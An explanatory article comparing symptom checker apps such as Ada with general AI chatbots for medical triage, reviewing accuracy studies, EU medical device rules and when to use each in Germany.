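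Research on symptom checkers has produced mixed results, according to *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Einsatz von Symptom-Checker-Apps im Gesundheitskontext*, recommendations from a German research project on the ethical, legal and social questions the apps raise. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review in which accuracy varied more among symptom checkers than among language models or lay people. The paper's own study tested one symptom checker on cases that had been triaged wrongly and reported to the authorities. The program was accurate in 91 percent of them and safe in 94 percent. Someone who picks an app at random can't count on results this good, so a comparative test like the foundation's is useful.

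### The case for replacing symptom checkers with language models

Researchers at the Max Delbrück Center, also in Berlin, think language models could replace less accurate symptom checkers. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage*, Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) tested three Claude models and a version that could search 30 million abstracts of medical articles. They used the records of 2,000 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. In one condition, the models received only the symptoms and personal details, as if the patient were at home. In the other, they also received measurements such as temperature, heart rate and blood pressure.

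Given the information available at home, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one suitable type of specialist among its three suggestions in 88 percent of cases, and at least one correct diagnosis in 82 percent. It chose the correct urgency level out of five in 62 percent of cases. Counting answers that were one level too urgent as correct, except for the most critical patients, raised that figure to 83 percent. Adding the measurements improved its results by at most about two percentage points.

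Symptom checkers put the correct diagnosis first in only 19 to 38 percent of cases and among the first three in 33 to 58 percent, according to a 2022 study cited in the Max Delbrück Center's *AI helps people and doctors make medical decisions*. But that study used different cases and scoring rules, and Gaber and colleagues did not test any symptom checkers, so the lead of 82 percent over 58 percent is much less certain than it looks.

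The Berlin study also relied on the technology it was testing to grade the answers. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to derive the correct specialists from the patients' final diagnoses and to assess whether the suggested diagnoses were right. Doctors who checked a sample found 97 percent of the specialists acceptable. When two doctors reviewed the model's assessment of a diagnosis, at least one agreed with it in 96 percent of cases, but both agreed in only 71 percent. The symptom descriptions came from physicians' notes, so they did not reproduce the patients' own omissions and odd wording.

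Finally, the data contained few patients at the second-lowest level of urgency and none at the lowest, so the study couldn't show whether the models would tell someone to stay at home. That was where the apps did better in Kopka's study. Both results can be right, because language models seem better at naming an illness or a specialist, while good symptom checkers seem better at recognising when someone doesn't need to see a doctor.

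### No direct comparison of the 2026 products

No published study seems to have tested 2026 chatbots and symptom checkers on the same cases. Kopka's team tested symptom checker apps between October 2023 and January 2024, and language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in November 2023. The group's 2026 study, which apparently used the same 45 cases, found that GPT-5.2 still hardly ever recommended self-care. That study included no new results for apps.

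The comparison in *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, published in 2023, was uneven because ChatGPT received information that an ordinary user would not have supplied. Forty emergency patients described their symptoms to Ada, and a research assistant then entered their data, including their answers to Ada's questions, into ChatGPT and the symptom checker WebMD.

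Larger and newer studies tend to leave out symptom checker apps. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared the urgency levels chosen by seven language models, including versions of GPT-5, with those chosen by physicians for 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best models agreed with the physicians in 61.7 percent of cases.

A fair comparison is difficult because a symptom checker asks questions that a written case may not answer. If the person entering the case guesses, the result partly reflects the guess. Kopka's slides from June 2026 list proposed remedies, including having at least three people enter each case, or having a language model play the patient and answer only what the program asks.

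Researchers now also have a suitable source of German cases. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) describes how to build cases from contacts with 116117, the phone line and website of Germany's on-call medical service. The researchers started with 3.2 million requests, according to Kopka's slides, and condensed them into 514 groups of similar cases. Each case is weighted by the number of real contacts it represents, and the set deliberately includes rare emergencies. Testing Ada, Symptomate and the five chatbots on such cases would settle much of the argument about how these tools compare.

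### Why Ada is a medical device and ChatGPT usually is not

European law treats chatbots and symptom checkers differently even when a user asks them the same question. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating an illness. The maker's statements on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation determine this purpose. How people use the product does not decide its status, and the regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in health care.

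In 2012, the European Court of Justice applied the same idea under the older rules to equipment that records brain activity. It held that the equipment was not a medical device if the manufacturer did not intend it for medical use.

The regulation applies to Ada because its stated purpose is to assess symptoms. Ada Health announced Ada's certification on its press page, *Presse*, in December 2022. According to *Ada symptom checker review (UK GP, 2026)*, a blog post by iatroX, another medical software company, Ada describes its app as a class IIa device, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. An independent body must approve devices in this class before the maker can sell them. Ada also states that its results are not a diagnosis. This disclaimer does not exempt it, because information that helps someone decide whether to see a doctor can serve a medical purpose.

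The makers of general chatbots disclaim any medical purpose. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional, and the company says that even ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Google tells users in its terms not to rely on its AI services for medical advice. Millions of people rely on chatbots for medical advice anyway, and the companies know it. The disclaimers may not always protect a company, because advertising also helps determine a product's intended purpose. A company that promotes its chatbot as a way to check symptoms would find it harder to argue that it sells a general-purpose product.

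For users, the main benefit of certification is that the maker is responsible for the product's medical performance. The maker must evaluate the product clinically, watch for problems after the sale, report serious incidents and, unlike a chatbot company, get approval for significant changes. But certification does not guarantee good advice, as Ada's middling rank in the Berlin study shows.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly by putting some medical software into lower risk classes. Gaber and colleagues also point to the EU's AI Act, which classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and requires makers to test and monitor them. That classification also depends on the intended purpose, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone describes chest pain to it. Kopka's slides cite a German provision, § 360b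 GeDIG, for the measures that evaluators should report. These include sensitivity (the share of urgent cases a program recognises), specificity (the share of harmless cases it recognises) and how easily lay people can understand the advice.

### Combining the two programs

Kopka argues that language models and symptom checkers together could help people better understand and use health information. Their strengths complement each other. A language model could turn "my chest goes tight on the stairs" into the terms a symptom checker uses. The symptom checker would then ask its set questions and assess the urgency, and the language model would explain the result in everyday words.

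Combining a chatbot with a symptom checker might reduce two problems seen in the Oxford trial, where people left out symptoms and overlooked the right answer in long replies. The Berlin group's randomised experiment with 600 participants gives this idea some further support, because good symptom checkers helped people choose self-care when it was appropriate, while ChatGPT made this harder. But participants used the two kinds of program separately, so the experiment could not show how a combination would perform.

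Ada already has a partial version. According to its terms, one language model refines the list of possible illnesses, and another may help users describe their symptoms. The first model does more than translate, because it influences the medical result.

A combination can also add errors. If the language model records "dizzy" when the user meant "faint", even a symptom checker that works correctly will assess the wrong symptom. If the model adds "but do see a doctor" to every explanation, the symptom checker's advantage disappears. A sensible design would show the symptom checker's recommendation unchanged, next to the model's explanation. Users can already do something similar by running a symptom checker first and then asking a chatbot to explain terms in the result.

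### Which source of help to use

The choice depends mainly on what the person needs to decide. Chatbots are weakest at judging urgency, so a well-tested symptom checker is better than a chatbot for someone who doesn't know whether to see a doctor. For minor complaints, a pharmacist is another good option. Eigen (2026) reports in *Head to the pharmacy instead of the waiting room* that Ada has recommended a pharmacy for certain symptoms in the Swiss health app Compassana since January 2026.

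Chatbots are more useful once a doctor has made the diagnosis. In a Bitkom survey that the Rhein-Zeitung reported in November 2026, many users said AI often explains symptoms more clearly than doctors. But a clear explanation can be wrong, and the newspaper's headline figure is that one in five disregards doctors' recommendations. Using a chatbot to prepare for an appointment carries less risk, because the doctor can correct mistakes the same day. A chatbot can organise a muddled medical history and suggest questions to ask, although none of the studies above measured whether this leads to better care.

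The table assumes that the person is in Germany.

| Situation | Where to turn first | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency signs, such as chest pain that does not go away, sudden paralysis or severe breathlessness | Call 112 without asking a program | Lay people recognise most emergencies, and both kinds of program miss some | Good |
| New, unclear symptoms | A well-rated symptom checker, then a family doctor or 116117 if doubt remains | It asks about details the user may not think of and judges urgency less crudely | Moderate; the apps' results date from 2023–24 |
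| Minor complaint | A symptom checker or a pharmacist | Chatbots rarely tell people that they can stay at home | Good on the chatbots' weakness, moderate on the apps, little on pharmacists |
| Understanding a diagnosis | A chatbot for the explanation, the treating doctor for any decision | Chatbots can explain terms and answer follow-up questions, but they make mistakes | Moderate |
| Preparing for an appointment | A chatbot, or the summary from a symptom checker | The doctor will check the information anyway | Weak, but the risk is low |
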